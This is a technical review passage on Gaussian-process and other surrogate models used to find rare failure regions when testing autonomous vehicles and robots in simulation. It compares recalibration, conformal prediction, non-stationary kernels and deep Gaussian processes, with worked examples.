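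Noise also exposed a problem with pass-or-fail scores. In one underwater scenario, the vehicle got home safely about half the time and otherwise hit an obstacle on the way back, because small errors in its estimated position changed when it decided to return. Testers want to find decisions like this, but the mission-success score varied less in this scenario than in others where the vehicle merely missed its target by a few metres. The distance to the survey area did vary sharply in this scenario.

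Mullins and colleagues therefore began to group runs by continuous measures, such as the distance to a waypoint, as well as by pass or fail. They checked the result by training a decision tree to distinguish the two sides of each boundary. As they increased the drift in the vehicle's navigation, the tree's error on the pass-or-fail boundaries rose to the level of chance, while its error on the boundaries from continuous measures stayed the same. They warn, however, that using too many measures at once dilutes the search. The grouping also helps interpret only completed runs, so it can't reveal a decision that no run has triggered.

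### US defence guidance

Defence analysts call surrogates *metamodels*, and US guidance recommends different ones for different types of output. Haman and Miller (2022), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommend a GP in their paper *Metamodeling Techniques for Verification and Validation of Modeling and Simulation Data* when a deterministic simulation returns a continuous number, such as a radar cross-section. For a deterministic output that takes separate values, such as the classification of a threat, they recommend a decision tree or a *nearest-neighbour* model, which copies the result of the closest test. For simulations with randomness, they recommend a generalised additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each input.

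This division matches the scores of autonomous systems with the wrong type of surrogate. The closest approach to an obstacle is a continuous number, so a GP is recommended, even if the control software makes that number jump from 18 m to zero. An output can be a continuous number without varying smoothly with the inputs.

Haman and Miller list two potential problems with GPs: outputs with natural limits, such as probabilities, and categorical inputs. They don't list jumps in a continuous output. The closest they come to a warning is a footnote saying that stationary kernels can be inappropriate when the output varies more in one region than in another. They leave this issue out of what they describe as an introductory paper.

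Switching to one of the models for discrete outputs would not by itself solve the problem. Haman and Miller illustrate these models with a fictitious gun that hits or misses depending on its model, the shell's speed and the angle of fire. The tree and the nearest-neighbour model both reproduce every run exactly, but they predict quite different regions of hits and misses between the runs. If no run landed in a small failure region, both would predict a pass throughout it. Haman and Miller acknowledge that the nearest-neighbour model still depends on the assumption that nearby points have similar values.

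The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) summarises the same recommendations, with the same division by type of output. Its advice on sample size comes closer to the problem. The department notes that testers often misjudge how complex the output is because of things like "nested statements in software". It therefore recommends treating the usual ten tests per input as a minimum and running more if the output changes rapidly. If some inputs are categories, the minimum becomes ten times the number of continuous inputs times the number of combinations of categories.

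The naval mission has 17 continuous inputs and six possible orders for its three survey areas, so the rule gives 1,020 runs. If one scenario in 8,000 fails, 1,020 random runs would miss every failure 88% of the time. The Department of Defense calls its rules a starting point, but a tester can't know that the output changes rapidly until a run lands in a region where it does.

Both documents also advise testers to set some runs aside and check the surrogate's predictions against them. This is good practice for measuring overall accuracy, but here the runs set aside would probably miss the failure region. If a tester set aside a fifth of the 1,020 runs, the chance that even one of them fell in that region would be about 2.5%. The Department of Defense plans to add GP models in later editions, which would be a natural place to warn about jumps.

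### Drones, robots and cars in 2025 and 2026

RAPT's GP rule is still in use. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation*, applied it to a simulated team of drones searching an area for targets. They varied two inputs and recorded two scores, which they modelled together with a *multi-output GP*, a GP that also learns how the scores are correlated. A pattern in one score can distort such a model's prediction of the other, so they designed a correction. They applied the rule once with a standard multi-output GP and once with the corrected one.

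The search using the standard model found 321 pairs of neighbouring scenarios with different outcomes, and the search using the corrected model found 319. Although these counts are nearly equal, the standard search took no samples where the first input lay between 35 and 45 and the second between 15 and 25. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model's predicted scores were wrong in some areas and that the search kept testing places where the model already predicted steep slopes. A tester who saw only the number of pairs would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

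The corrected search may have reached the empty block partly because it ran more tests. Jiang and colleagues' cluster analysis includes a total of 409 scenarios from the corrected search and 320 from the standard one. The true boundaries were also unknown. They discarded groups of fewer than three scenarios as noise because they considered such points unlikely to lie on a real boundary. This is reasonable for long boundaries, but it would discard a pocket that the search had hit only once or twice.

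The recent paper *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* replaces the GP with a neural network and adds a second source of information, a *proxy* that stands in for the system under test and takes fewer resources to test. For a four-legged robot, the proxy was a simulation and the target was the real machine. For a robot arm, both were simulators that differed in their visuals. The other two tasks covered motion planning and perception for cars. With the same number of target tests, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, including severe failures that some of those methods missed.

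The method chooses each batch of tests in four steps:

1. Select candidates that lie far from earlier tests or between clusters of them, regardless of their predicted scores.
2. Predict the average score in a neighbourhood around each candidate with the neural network, and correct it with proxy runs.
3. Keep the candidates whose corrected prediction is a failure.
4. Group these into clusters and test the one nearest the centre of each.

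The correction in the second step compares two sets of proxy runs. Suppose the network predicts an average margin of 6 m for some scenarios near the candidate, and the proxy averages 7 m on the same scenarios. Another set of proxy runs nearby averages 5 m. If past results suggest that the target changes half as much as the proxy, the method lowers the network's prediction by half of the 2 m difference between the proxy averages, from 6 m to 5 m.

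The proxy could help a great deal in finding pockets of failure. If it runs the same control logic as the target, it has the same thresholds, and thousands of fast runs are more likely to land in a pocket than a few dozen slow ones. The team could run the proxy 2,000 times for the four-legged robot, at about two seconds per run, but only 110 times for the robot arm, at about 83 seconds per run.

Averaging, by contrast, can hide a small pocket of low scores. If a pocket scoring −10 m fills 1% of a neighbourhood that otherwise scores +8 m, the average is +7.8 m. The third step then rejects the candidate, even though the first step may well have picked a scenario inside an unexplored pocket. Smaller neighbourhoods would dilute the pocket less but would need more proxy runs to cover the space.

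*DreamTest* (2026) models the whole run instead of just its score. It trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what an agent will observe, what it will do next and whether the run will end in failure. Earlier tools such as SAMOTA, which tests driving systems, used GPs and other classical surrogates. In principle, a model that predicts each action could reproduce a switch in behaviour that a model of the final score would smooth over, though it would still have to learn the switch from runs that contain it. The evaluation of *DreamTest* included five sets of scenarios unlike those in its training data. It also grouped failures into between 2 and 40 clusters, and the method covered the most clusters for almost every number of clusters tried.

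Learned surrogates struggle in unfamiliar conditions. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) found that a model trained to predict how closely a drone would pass an obstacle transferred poorly between missions with different flight paths. The same obstacle position can be harmless on a straight leg and dangerous near a turn, so a surrogate needs information about the route as well as the obstacle.

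The main results of these robot and drone studies compare one method with another, which is useful for choosing a tool. None of them measures the share of all failures that a method found, so finding twice as many could mean going from 40% to 80%, or from 1% to 2%. A tester could measure that share on a set of recorded driving scenes, because the set is finite and the tester could run the perception system on every scene.

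*Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) tested its surrogate on a known failure, a control flaw modelled on one reported in the PX4 drone software. The surrogate is a cut-down version of the drone rather than a statistical model. It keeps only the control logic and physics relevant to one safety rule, so it can preserve thresholds in that logic instead of smoothing them away. A full simulation took more than 24 seconds to reach the faulty condition, while the surrogate took less than half a second per run. At those speeds, the 24,000 random runs needed to find a one-in-8,000 failure with 95% probability would take more than six days in the full simulation and under three and a half hours with the surrogate. However, recovering one known flaw is a modest test, and the method requires access to the control software and a correct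 choice of which parts to keep.

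## Can recalibrating the uncertainty repair the problem?

If a GP's error bars are too narrow, an obvious remedy is to widen them. *Recalibration* keeps the predicted scores and changes only the error bars, usually based on how large the model's errors have been so far.

The standard measure is *coverage*, the share of cases in which the true score falls inside the stated interval. A model's 95% intervals should contain the true score 95% of the time, and if they contain it only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident. A case can be a repeated noisy experiment on the same system, a randomly drawn function, or a randomly drawn scenario, and the same intervals can have good coverage under one definition and poor coverage under another.

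In the pocket halfway between two passing tests, the squared-exponential kernel predicts a score of +1 with a standard deviation of 0.044, so its 95% interval runs from +0.91 to +1.09. A tester would have to make the interval about 12 times as wide to reach the failure threshold at 0, and 23 times as wide to contain the true score of −1.

### Overconfidence with a fitted length scale

Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, prove that a close relative of the squared-exponential kernel gives uncertainty intervals that are too narrow for a large class of functions when maximum likelihood sets its length scale. In their idealised model, the tester observes the whole function along a line, with random noise that weakens as a number n grows. The theorem covers functions that can be written as a sum of waves of increasing frequency,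 where the i-th wave has a squared size between m/i^(1+2β) and M/i^(1+2β) for some positive m, M and β. Such functions have detail at every frequency, whereas under the kernel's prior, detail shrinks exponentially as frequency increases. As n grows, coverage falls to zero, even if the tester widens the intervals by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n).

Some functions with jumps belong to this class. For example, a score that steps from 1 to 0 halfway along the line is a sum of the cosine waves that Hadji and Szábo use in one of their simulations. The i-th wave has size 1/(π(i − ½)), which fits the class with β = ½, so the overconfidence theorem applies directly to this score.

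Widening by a multiple of log n works under an extra condition, the *polished tail*. Beyond some frequency, each block of waves must have at least a fixed fraction of the total energy of all the finer waves, so that visible detail is a fair guide to hidden detail. The single step meets this condition, but a narrow pocket meets it only at very high frequencies. If the pocket fills 0.01% of the line, its first 100 waves hold about 1% of its energy, so the coarse detail reveals almost nothing about the rest.

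Hadji and Szábo also fitted GPs to noisy measurements of a continuous function and repeated the experiment 100 times. With 1,000 measurements, the standard 95% interval never contained the true value at the function's highest point. Widening the intervals by a factor of log n, about seven here, raised coverage there to 100%. They prefer to shorten the fitted length scale, which roughly doubled the width but gave only 50% coverage at the highest point.

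A factor of log n is too small for the pocket anyway. It is 2.4 for the eleven tests in the earlier example and doesn't reach 12 until n exceeds 160,000. The theorem also measures error as a root-mean-square average over the whole line. If a prediction is 18 m too high throughout a pocket filling 0.01% of the line, and right everywhere else, its error by that measure is only 0.18 m.

### What fitting the overall scale can do

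The estimate of the signal standard deviation σ also rises when scores fall far from their predictions. For noise-free scores, the maximum-likelihood estimate σ̂ can be calculated by predicting each test from the ones before it and dividing the squared error by the predictive variance with σ set to 1. The average of these ratios is σ̂². A single test in the pocket, 45 standard deviations from its prediction, was therefore enough to raise σ̂ to 26.

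Karvonen (2021) proves in *Estimation of the Scale Parameter for a Misspecified Gaussian Process Model* that fitting σ² corrects the variance at the right rate, on average, when random functions are rougher than the kernel assumes. For example, suppose there are two input parameters and the model uses a Matérn 5/2 kernel, but the functions follow a Matérn 1/2 process. With ten times as many tests, the model's variance at fixed σ falls about 316-fold, when it should fall only about 3.2-fold. The fitted σ² grows about 100-fold, which makes up the difference. Because the result concerns only rates, the intervals can still be too narrow by a constant factor.

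The guarantee is weaker for a single fixed function. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation* (Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) studies noise-free tests spread evenly over the space, with a Matérn-type kernel. It shows that the ratio of the real error to the stated standard deviation grows no faster than √N for N tests, apart from logarithmic factors, and describes this as "slowly" overconfident at worst. Going from 10 to 1,000 tests could still make the ratio ten times larger, although the paper's limited numerical experiments suggest that the bound is pessimistic.

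Neither result covers functions that jump. For functions rougher than the kernel implies, Karvonen and colleagues require a degree of smoothness whose whole-number part exceeds half the number of parameters. The function therefore needs at least one derivative for one parameter, three for five parameters and ten for Mullins's 18-parameter mission. A function that jumps across a surface has a smoothness below ½ on this scale, however many parameters there are. Karvonen's random functions are continuous, so they exclude jumps as well. Both analyses also hold the length scale fixed, whereas testers usually fit it.

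### A local correction for misjudged smoothness

A single σ widens or narrows every interval by the same factor. In June 2026 a new estimator tried to make the correction local. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, compares the GP's stated variance with its actual errors, and carries the comparison over to nearby untested points:

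1. Split the tests at random into five groups. Fit the GP to four of them, predict the fifth, and rotate until every test has had a turn. Repeat with 20 different splits.
2. At each test, average the squared errors, subtract the noise variance, and divide by the average variance that the GP stated. A ratio of 4 means that typical errors were twice the stated standard deviation.
3. Limit each ratio to between 0.5 and 4, because single squared errors are erratic.
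4. At an untested point, take a weighted average of the ratios, with more weight on nearby tests, and multiply the GP's variance by it.
5. If the errors include more extreme values than a bell curve allows, widen the interval further with a Student-t distribution.

Rivera tried this on random functions of two inputs, with 36, 49 or 100 noisy tests. The model always used a squared-exponential kernel, while the functions came from that kernel or from rougher ones. Rivera repeated each combination 1,000 times. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals near the centre of the square, with 100 tests in a Latin hypercube. The bootstrap column shows results for an older correction, which allows for errors in the fitted settings but not for a wrong kernel.

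| True process | Standard GP | Bootstrap correction | Rivera's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (model correct) | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 84% | 88% | 97% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 77% | 81% | 94% |
| Matérn 1/2 | 63% | 68% | 81% |

The correction clearly helps, but when the model is right, it makes the interval about 70% wider than the standard one. With the roughest functions, the corrected interval still misses the true value almost one time in five. More tests did not improve the standard GP's coverage for those functions, which was 64% with 36 tests and 63% with 100. Rivera proves that when the assumed smoothness is wrong in this way, part of the error never disappears.

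Even the roughest of these functions is continuous and equally rough everywhere. The method relies on that regularity because it assumes the required correction varies smoothly across the space. But a mission score may be flat over most of the space and drop abruptly in one spot.

The variance ratio is capped at 4, so recalibration can at most double the standard deviation in the passing gap. Even with the widest Student-t adjustment, the interval would run from about +0.75 to +1.25. In practice it wouldn't widen that much, because the passing scores are identical and there are no held-out errors from which to compute a ratio.

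### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* drops assumptions about smoothness altogether. It measures how wrong the surrogate is on runs that it hasn't seen, and sets the width of the intervals accordingly. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) describes the *split* version for a GP, which for a mission simulator would go as follows:

1. Run a batch of random scenarios and keep them out of the fit. These are the calibration runs.
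2. For each one, divide the size of the surrogate's error by its stated standard deviation.
3. Sort the results. With 99 calibration runs and a 95% target, take the 95th smallest and call it q.
4. For a new scenario, use the interval m(x) ± q·s(x).

If the new scenario comes from the same random source as the calibration runs, its error ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of falling within the first 95. This argument relies on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration runs and the new run doesn't change their joint probabilities. The argument holds even if the score jumps. Because the randomness comes from the choice of scenarios, the method also suits deterministic simulators. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) uses it for such simulators with a different kind of surrogate.

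The method needs at least 19 calibration runs for a 95% interval. With fewer, no error ratio ranks high enough to support one, and *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) makes the interval infinite.

Setting runs aside is wasteful when each takes hours. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, instead leave out one run at a time and refit. They tried this on 1,000 runs of a simulator that the French utility EDF uses to study clogging in nuclear steam generators. A Matérn 5/2 GP explained 99.7% of the variance, but its 95% intervals contained only 88.5% of the 200 results kept for testing. One conformal version raised coverage to 95.5% with intervals about 12% wider. With a Matérn 1/2 kernel, the GP's intervals were too wide and covered 97.5%. The same method narrowed them by a third,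 which lowered coverage to 92.5%, slightly below the target.

That ability to narrow intervals is a disadvantage when searching for pockets. If all 99 calibration runs return the predicted score of +1, every error is zero and so is q. The interval in the pocket then shrinks to the single value +1, and the 95% guarantee still holds.

### Right on average, wrong in the pocket

The guarantee can hold because it averages over scenarios. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* writes the requirement as

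∫ p(x) P(R(x) ≤ q) dx = 1 − α

where p(x) is the probability density of scenario x, R(x) is the size of the surrogate's error there, and α is the permitted share of misses, here 5%. Errors in one place can offset accuracy in another. If the intervals are wrong throughout a pocket that fills 0.01% of the space, they need to be right in 95.01% of the rest to reach 95% overall. The permitted 5% of misses has room for 500 pockets of that size.

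A guarantee for each individual scenario would solve this, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data. According to *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), when the inputs are continuous, any method with such a guarantee would have to give intervals too wide to be useful.

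A tester could ask for an intermediate guarantee, such as 95% coverage within every region that fills at least 0.01% of the space. Limiting misses over the whole space to 5% of 0.01%, or one in 200,000, would be enough to ensure this. But a finite interval at that level needs 199,999 calibration runs. About 20 of those runs would land in the pocket and fail, so the tester would find the pocket without the intervals.

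### When the search chooses the tests

Calibration also depends on how the new scenarios are chosen. An acquisition function favors unusual ones, so their errors are no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration errors. Even a regular grid of tests breaks exchangeability, which is one reason Rivera left conformal methods out of the comparison.

In an adaptive search, the surrogate's predictions determine which scenarios are tested, and the results then update the surrogate. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) introduced the term *feedback covariate shift* for this situation. The remedy is to weight each calibration run by the probability that the search would choose its scenario, divided by the probability that the original random draw would have chosen it.

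For example, a search might take 90% of its tests from a strip along a known boundary that fills 10% of the space. A calibration run in the strip then gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a run elsewhere gets 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. A new scenario in the strip also gets a weight of 9, and the method treats its error as infinite because the error is still unknown. With 100 calibration runs, whose weights add up to about 100, the new scenario accounts for 9/109 of the total weight, or 8.3%. That exceeds the permitted 5%, so the interval is infinite. To get a finite interval, the tester needs about 171 calibration runs instead of 19.

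With feedback, the weights depend on the scores used to train the surrogate. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift* extends the method to this case and obtains valid intervals for any regression model. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) uses conformal intervals in the search to keep it from moving too far from regions where the data support the surrogate.

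Computing the weights requires knowing the probability that the search will choose each scenario. A rule that always takes the best candidate gives every other scenario a probability of zero, which leaves the calibration runs with no weight. The search therefore has to choose partly at random. The weighting then restores 95% coverage on average over the scenarios that the search tends to pick. If the search avoids the gap that contains the pocket, that gap contributes even less to the average than it would under random sampling.

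A simpler option is to let the search run without restrictions and calibrate on a separate batch of random runs. The resulting intervals are valid for new random scenarios, but not for the scenario the search selects next.

### Observed and unobserved roughness

Recalibration is most useful after the tests have found a boundary. Held-out predictions near the boundary are then badly wrong, and a local correction can use those errors to widen the intervals there without changing them in the flat parts of the space. Before the tests find the boundary, recalibration has no such errors to use.

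A tester can still widen every interval by a fixed factor as a precaution. With the squared-exponential kernel, a factor of 12 would make the straddle rule score the middle of the gap at least as high as a known boundary, so the search would explore more. But it would also raise the score of every other gap of that width, and the figure of 12 is based on the depth of the pocket, which a tester wouldn't know before finding it.

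Recalibration can even hide a failure that a test has found. With 99 calibration runs and a 95% target, the four largest errors have no effect on q, however large they are. If one of those runs fails unexpectedly, the intervals may not change, although the tester now knows where a real failure occurs. Testers should therefore examine the worst calibration errors individually before computing the quantile.

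## Do non-stationary kernels and deep Gaussian processes help?

Recalibration changes the width of the error bars but not the kernel, which is the source of the assumption of uniform smoothness. A *non-stationary* kernel lets the score vary quickly in one part of the scenario space and slowly in another. Once tests have shown where the score is rough, this can improve both the predictions and the choice of further tests. It helps much less in an untested region where every nearby test has passed.

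### Rougher stationary kernels

A simpler change is to keep a single length scale and choose a rougher kernel. Wycoff (2023), in *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions*, compared the squared-exponential, Matérn 5/2 and Matérn 3/2 kernels on two smooth functions and two functions with jumps. The functions had three, five or seven inputs, and each GP was fitted to between 50 and 200 tests. Each function varied along only one direction in its input space, and Wycoff measured how closely the fitted GP recovered that direction over 30 repetitions. Matérn 3/2, the roughest of the three kernels, did best on the functions with jumps, while the other two did better on the smooth functions.

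A tester who expects jumps therefore has some reason to prefer Matérn 3/2 among these three. But the jumps in this experiment cut right across the space, so 50 tests almost certainly landed on both sides. Even the best standard kernel can also predict badly. *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes* used ten tests per input on a step function with two or five inputs. Matérn 3/2 and the squared exponential both predicted the scores worse than the alternatives designed for jumps.

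Wycoff also found that the number of tests can change which input appears to matter more. One function jumped along its first input and curved smoothly along its second. The fitted GP ranked the smooth input higher with 30 or fewer random tests, but ranked the input with the jump higher with 40 or more, because the estimated slope across a jump grows as the tests get closer together. If straight lines join n evenly spaced tests of a step from 0 to 1, the slope is n − 1 in the gap that contains the step and zero everywhere else. A tester who ranks parameters by steepness after a small first batch may therefore put the one with the threshold last.

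### Letting the length scale vary

The *Gibbs kernel* replaces the fixed length scale with a function ℓ(x), which gives each scenario its own. With one parameter, it is

k(x, x′) = σ² √(2ℓ(x)ℓ(x′) / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²)) · exp(−(x − x′)² / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²))

If both scenarios have the same length scale ℓ, the square root equals 1 and the kernel reduces to the squared-exponential kernel. For two scenarios 0.05 apart, the correlation is then exp(−0.05²/(2 × 0.2²)) = 0.97 when ℓ is 0.2, and exp(−0.05²/(2 × 0.02²)) = 0.04 when ℓ is 0.02. Testing one scenario therefore almost determines the model's prediction for the other at the longer length scale, but has almost no effect on it at the shorter one.

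The table applies this to the pocket halfway between two passing tests 0.1 apart, with σ = 1 and a predicted score of +1.

| ℓ at the two tests | ℓ at the midpoint | Correlation of midpoint and test | Standard deviation at the midpoint | Stated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.044 | about 1 in 10¹¹³ |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 13% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 16% |

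A short length scale in the gap between tests is enough to remove the false confidence, even if the length scale at the tests themselves stays long.

If ℓ itself changes abruptly, from 0.2 to 0.02, the square root is 0.44 for two scenarios on either side of the change, however close they are. The model then allows the score to jump at that point. *Anomaly Detection and Removal Using Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes that estimates become uncertain where the length scale changes quickly, and that functions drawn from the kernel need not be continuous. A continuous prediction must miss by at least half the height of a jump, but this limit does not apply to a GP of this kind if ℓ changes abruptly where the score jumps.

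This is harder to fit because the tester has to find a whole function instead of a number, and usually one function per parameter. *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes* gives ℓ an S-shaped curve with only two settings to fit. However, the tester has to specify the parameter along which the score jumps, and the S-curves are centred on zero, which is where the test function had its step. *Environmental Sensor Placement with Convolutional Gaussian Neural Processes* (2022) instead builds each length-scale function from bumps on a 100-by-100 grid, which gives 20,000 weights to learn for two inputs. An equally fine grid in five parameters would need ten billion bumps for each function.

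According to *AK* (2022), the standard approach is to model the length scale ℓ with a second GP. *AK* instead combines GPs with preset length scales in a mixture that varies by location. This avoids learning ℓ directly, but the mixture still comes from the data.

Paciorek–Schervish kernels generalise the idea by giving each scenario a matrix instead of a length scale, so correlation can also fade at different rates in directions that aren't aligned with the parameter axes. This suits boundaries that depend on combinations of parameters, but in Mullins's 18-parameter mission the matrix would have 171 separate entries at every location. *Kriging via variably scaled kernels* points out that the Gibbs and Paciorek–Schervish kernels are the same when there is only one parameter and the base kernel is squared-exponential.

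### Stretching the inputs

*Input warping* keeps a stationary kernel but stretches some parts of the scenario space and compresses others before applying it. Doubling the distances between scenarios in one region has the same effect as halving the length scale there.

*Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-stationary Functions* (Snoek, Swersky and colleagues, 2014) warps each parameter separately with the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two settings determine the curve's shape, so 18 parameters need 36 extra settings. The program averages over many plausible values of these settings. By default it starts by assuming little or no warping, but a tester who expects roughness in the middle of a range or near one end can choose a different starting assumption.

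The method worked well on standard optimisation problems. On a function with six inputs and a minimum of −3.322, it averaged −3.317 after 100 runs, while an unwarped GP search averaged −3.133 after 200. On another function with two inputs, it reached the minimum within 40 runs. The unwarped search also reached it within the 200 runs the benchmark allowed, but may have needed fewer.

Warping one parameter at a time is a serious restriction when searching for failure pockets. Suppose a vehicle fails only when an obstacle's position is near 0.8 and the current is near 2 m/s. Stretching the obstacle axis around 0.8 stretches it for every current, start time and position of the other obstacles. The search then runs extra tests throughout that slab, even though most of it may be smooth.

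### A local kernel within a global one

An optimiser needs an accurate model mainly near the minimum. Martinez-Cantin (2016), in *Funneled Bayesian Optimization for Design, Tuning and Control of Autonomous Systems*, therefore adds a local kernel to a global one:

k(x, x′) = w₁(x) w₁(x′) k₁(x, x′) + w₂(x) w₂(x′) k₂(x, x′)

Here k₁ is the global kernel and k₂ the local one, each with its own length scales. The weight w₂ is largest at a centre that the program learns from the data, and the squares of the two weights add up to 1 everywhere. With d parameters, the program learns d length scales for each kernel and d coordinates for the centre, which makes 3d settings in total. Martinez-Cantin fixed the width of the local region by hand, because fitting the width often shrank the region until it contained too few tests to estimate a length scale.

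The method did best on functions with steep drops or large flat areas. On a two-input function that is flat except in one part of the space, it found the minimum within 35 runs in all 20 trials. In a control problem where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, it reached the best possible performance in every trial after 27 runs. It gained little on smooth functions.

These models also take much more computation than a stationary GP. The table gives average processor time per experiment. Martinez-Cantin ran all three methods on the same machine for each problem, but used different machines for different problems.

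| Problem | Runs | Stationary GP | Local plus global | Input warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat function with one active area, 2 inputs | 60 | 2 minutes | 41 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Walking robot, 8 inputs | 40 | 47 seconds | 7 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Function with many steep valleys, 10 inputs | 210 | 2.3 hours | 2.6 days | 51 days |

Most of the time went into sampling plausible settings. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how long each simulation takes. In the last problem, the local-plus-global kernel took about 60 hours longer than the stationary GP, enough time to run about 3,600 more simulations at one minute each, but far fewer if each took several hours.

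The settings are hard to learn from a small number of tests. *Local Nonstationarity for Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (Martinez-Cantin, 2015), an earlier version of this work, suggests using some early tests to learn them. Martinez-Cantin found that the most informative test was often right beside an earlier one, since two close tests show how quickly the score changes between them. A variant that takes less computation follows each early test with a second one a small random step away. In a mission simulator, such a pair would reveal an abrupt boundary only if the two tests fell on opposite sides of it.

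A related approach fits separate models and combines their predictions. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) gives a two-input example in which adding a local surrogate near the boundary cut the error in the estimated failure probability from 3.5% to 0.4%. The failure region filled about 2.5% of the space, and the global surrogate had already located it fairly well.

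### Deep Gaussian processes

A *deep Gaussian process* uses more GPs to learn the warp. In the usual two-layer version, the first layer turns each scenario into a new list of numbers, and an ordinary GP in the second layer predicts the score from those numbers. The first layer can bend the space in ways that depend on several parameters at once, so it isn't limited to stretching whole slabs of it.

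Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2023), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, used a deep Gaussian process to find the boundary between passing and failing conditions. The program has to infer where the first layer maps every test, which means 3,500 unknown numbers for 500 tests with seven parameters. It draws thousands of plausible versions of this mapping, averages their predictions, and repeats part of this work after every new test. The advantage is that the model's uncertainty depends on the tests' scores as well as their locations. In a two-input example, the standard deviation was high both near a steep drop and in areas far from any test.

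Their search chooses each new test in three steps:

1. Connect the existing tests into a net of triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and put a candidate in the middle of each. Add more candidates between the edge of the net and the limits of the space.
2. For each candidate, calculate the standard deviation and the *entropy*, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of failure. Entropy is highest when p is one half.
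3. Discard every candidate that another one beats on both measures, and pick at random from the rest.

The third step always keeps the candidate with the largest standard deviation, so the search always includes some exploration. Booth and colleagues added this safeguard because a search guided by entropy alone tends to cluster its tests around one part of the boundary.

They applied the method to a simulated aircraft wing section with seven inputs, where failure meant a lift-to-drag ratio below 3. After 200 runs, the first 100 of them spread evenly, the search identified failing conditions better than GPs and deep GPs fitted to 500 evenly spread runs. That saved nearly 12 hours of computing. On artificial functions, the deep GP also found a larger share of the failing scenarios than stationary GPs. Adding a third layer to the deep GP doubled the time it took without improving the results.

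None of these failure regions was small and hidden. The formula for one of the artificial functions puts failures in 22% of the space with two inputs and 31% with five, so 20 random starting tests in the five-input version would all miss them less than once in a thousand attempts. The wing failed only at low angles of attack and high speeds, in a corner of the space. Booth and colleagues say that a stationary GP may suffice if the failure region is very small or its boundary is simple, and that their exploratory search may then do worse than simpler rules.

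Yang, Ming and Guillas (2025), in *Sequential Design for Simulators with Sharp Variations via Deep Gaussian Process Gradients*, search for steepness directly. They derive a fast approximation to the slope of a deep GP and its uncertainty. The program then calculates the chance that the slope at each candidate exceeds a threshold, which it updates during the search, and favours candidates where that chance is near one half. As in Booth and colleagues' method, it balances this preference against the standard deviation of the predicted score. Unlike Mullins's rule for GPs, this rule can still favour a candidate where the prediction is flat if the slope there is uncertain enough.

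On functions with two and five inputs, the method had lower errors than stationary GPs and other non-stationary searches, both overall and near the steep part. It also did best on a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid, where small changes in two parameters switch the flow between steady and chaotic. After 150 to 200 runs, the region it marked as steep had narrowed to a band along the known boundary.

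Yang and colleagues warn that an evenly spread design can miss small regions of sharp change, yet their search starts from such a design. That choice did little harm in their experiments. The steep drop in their main two-input function divides the input space into parts of 42% and 58%, so even five random tests would include points on both sides about 92% of the time.

### Before the first failure

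All these models learn where the score is rough from tests that have shown roughness. Until a test lands in a pocket, they can be as confident about it as a stationary GP. *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026) notes that the Gibbs kernel becomes the ordinary squared-exponential kernel, which is stationary, when its length-scale functions are constant.

Passing tests can't correct this because, under the Gibbs kernel, the correlation between two tests depends on ℓ only at those two tests. A length scale of 0.02 inside an untested gap therefore fits the scores exactly as well as 0.2. The model has to infer ℓ there from its values at the neighbouring tests or from the tester's initial assumptions.

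With a warp, passing tests are evidence against roughness in the gap, because stretching the gap moves the tests on either side further apart. Suppose the eleven tests, spaced 0.1 apart, all score exactly the assumed mean, with σ = 1 and ℓ = 0.2. These scores are about 330 times more probable without a warp than with one that stretches a central gap until the two sides are uncorrelated. A deep GP averages over many warps, so it keeps some weight on those that stretch the gap, but how much depends on the assumptions made before testing.

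One control problem in Martinez-Cantin's experiments resembles the search for a small pocket of failures, but with success and failure reversed. Only a few settings of a simulated helicopter's controller avoided an early crash, and nearly all the others received the same lowest possible reward. His method improved the controller quickly, while the stationary and warped GPs made slow progress. But he enlarged the first batch to 40 runs and used a fixed space-filling design so that every method started with the same number of controllers that didn't crash early. The experiment therefore shows how well the local kernel exploits a small region after the first batch has found it.

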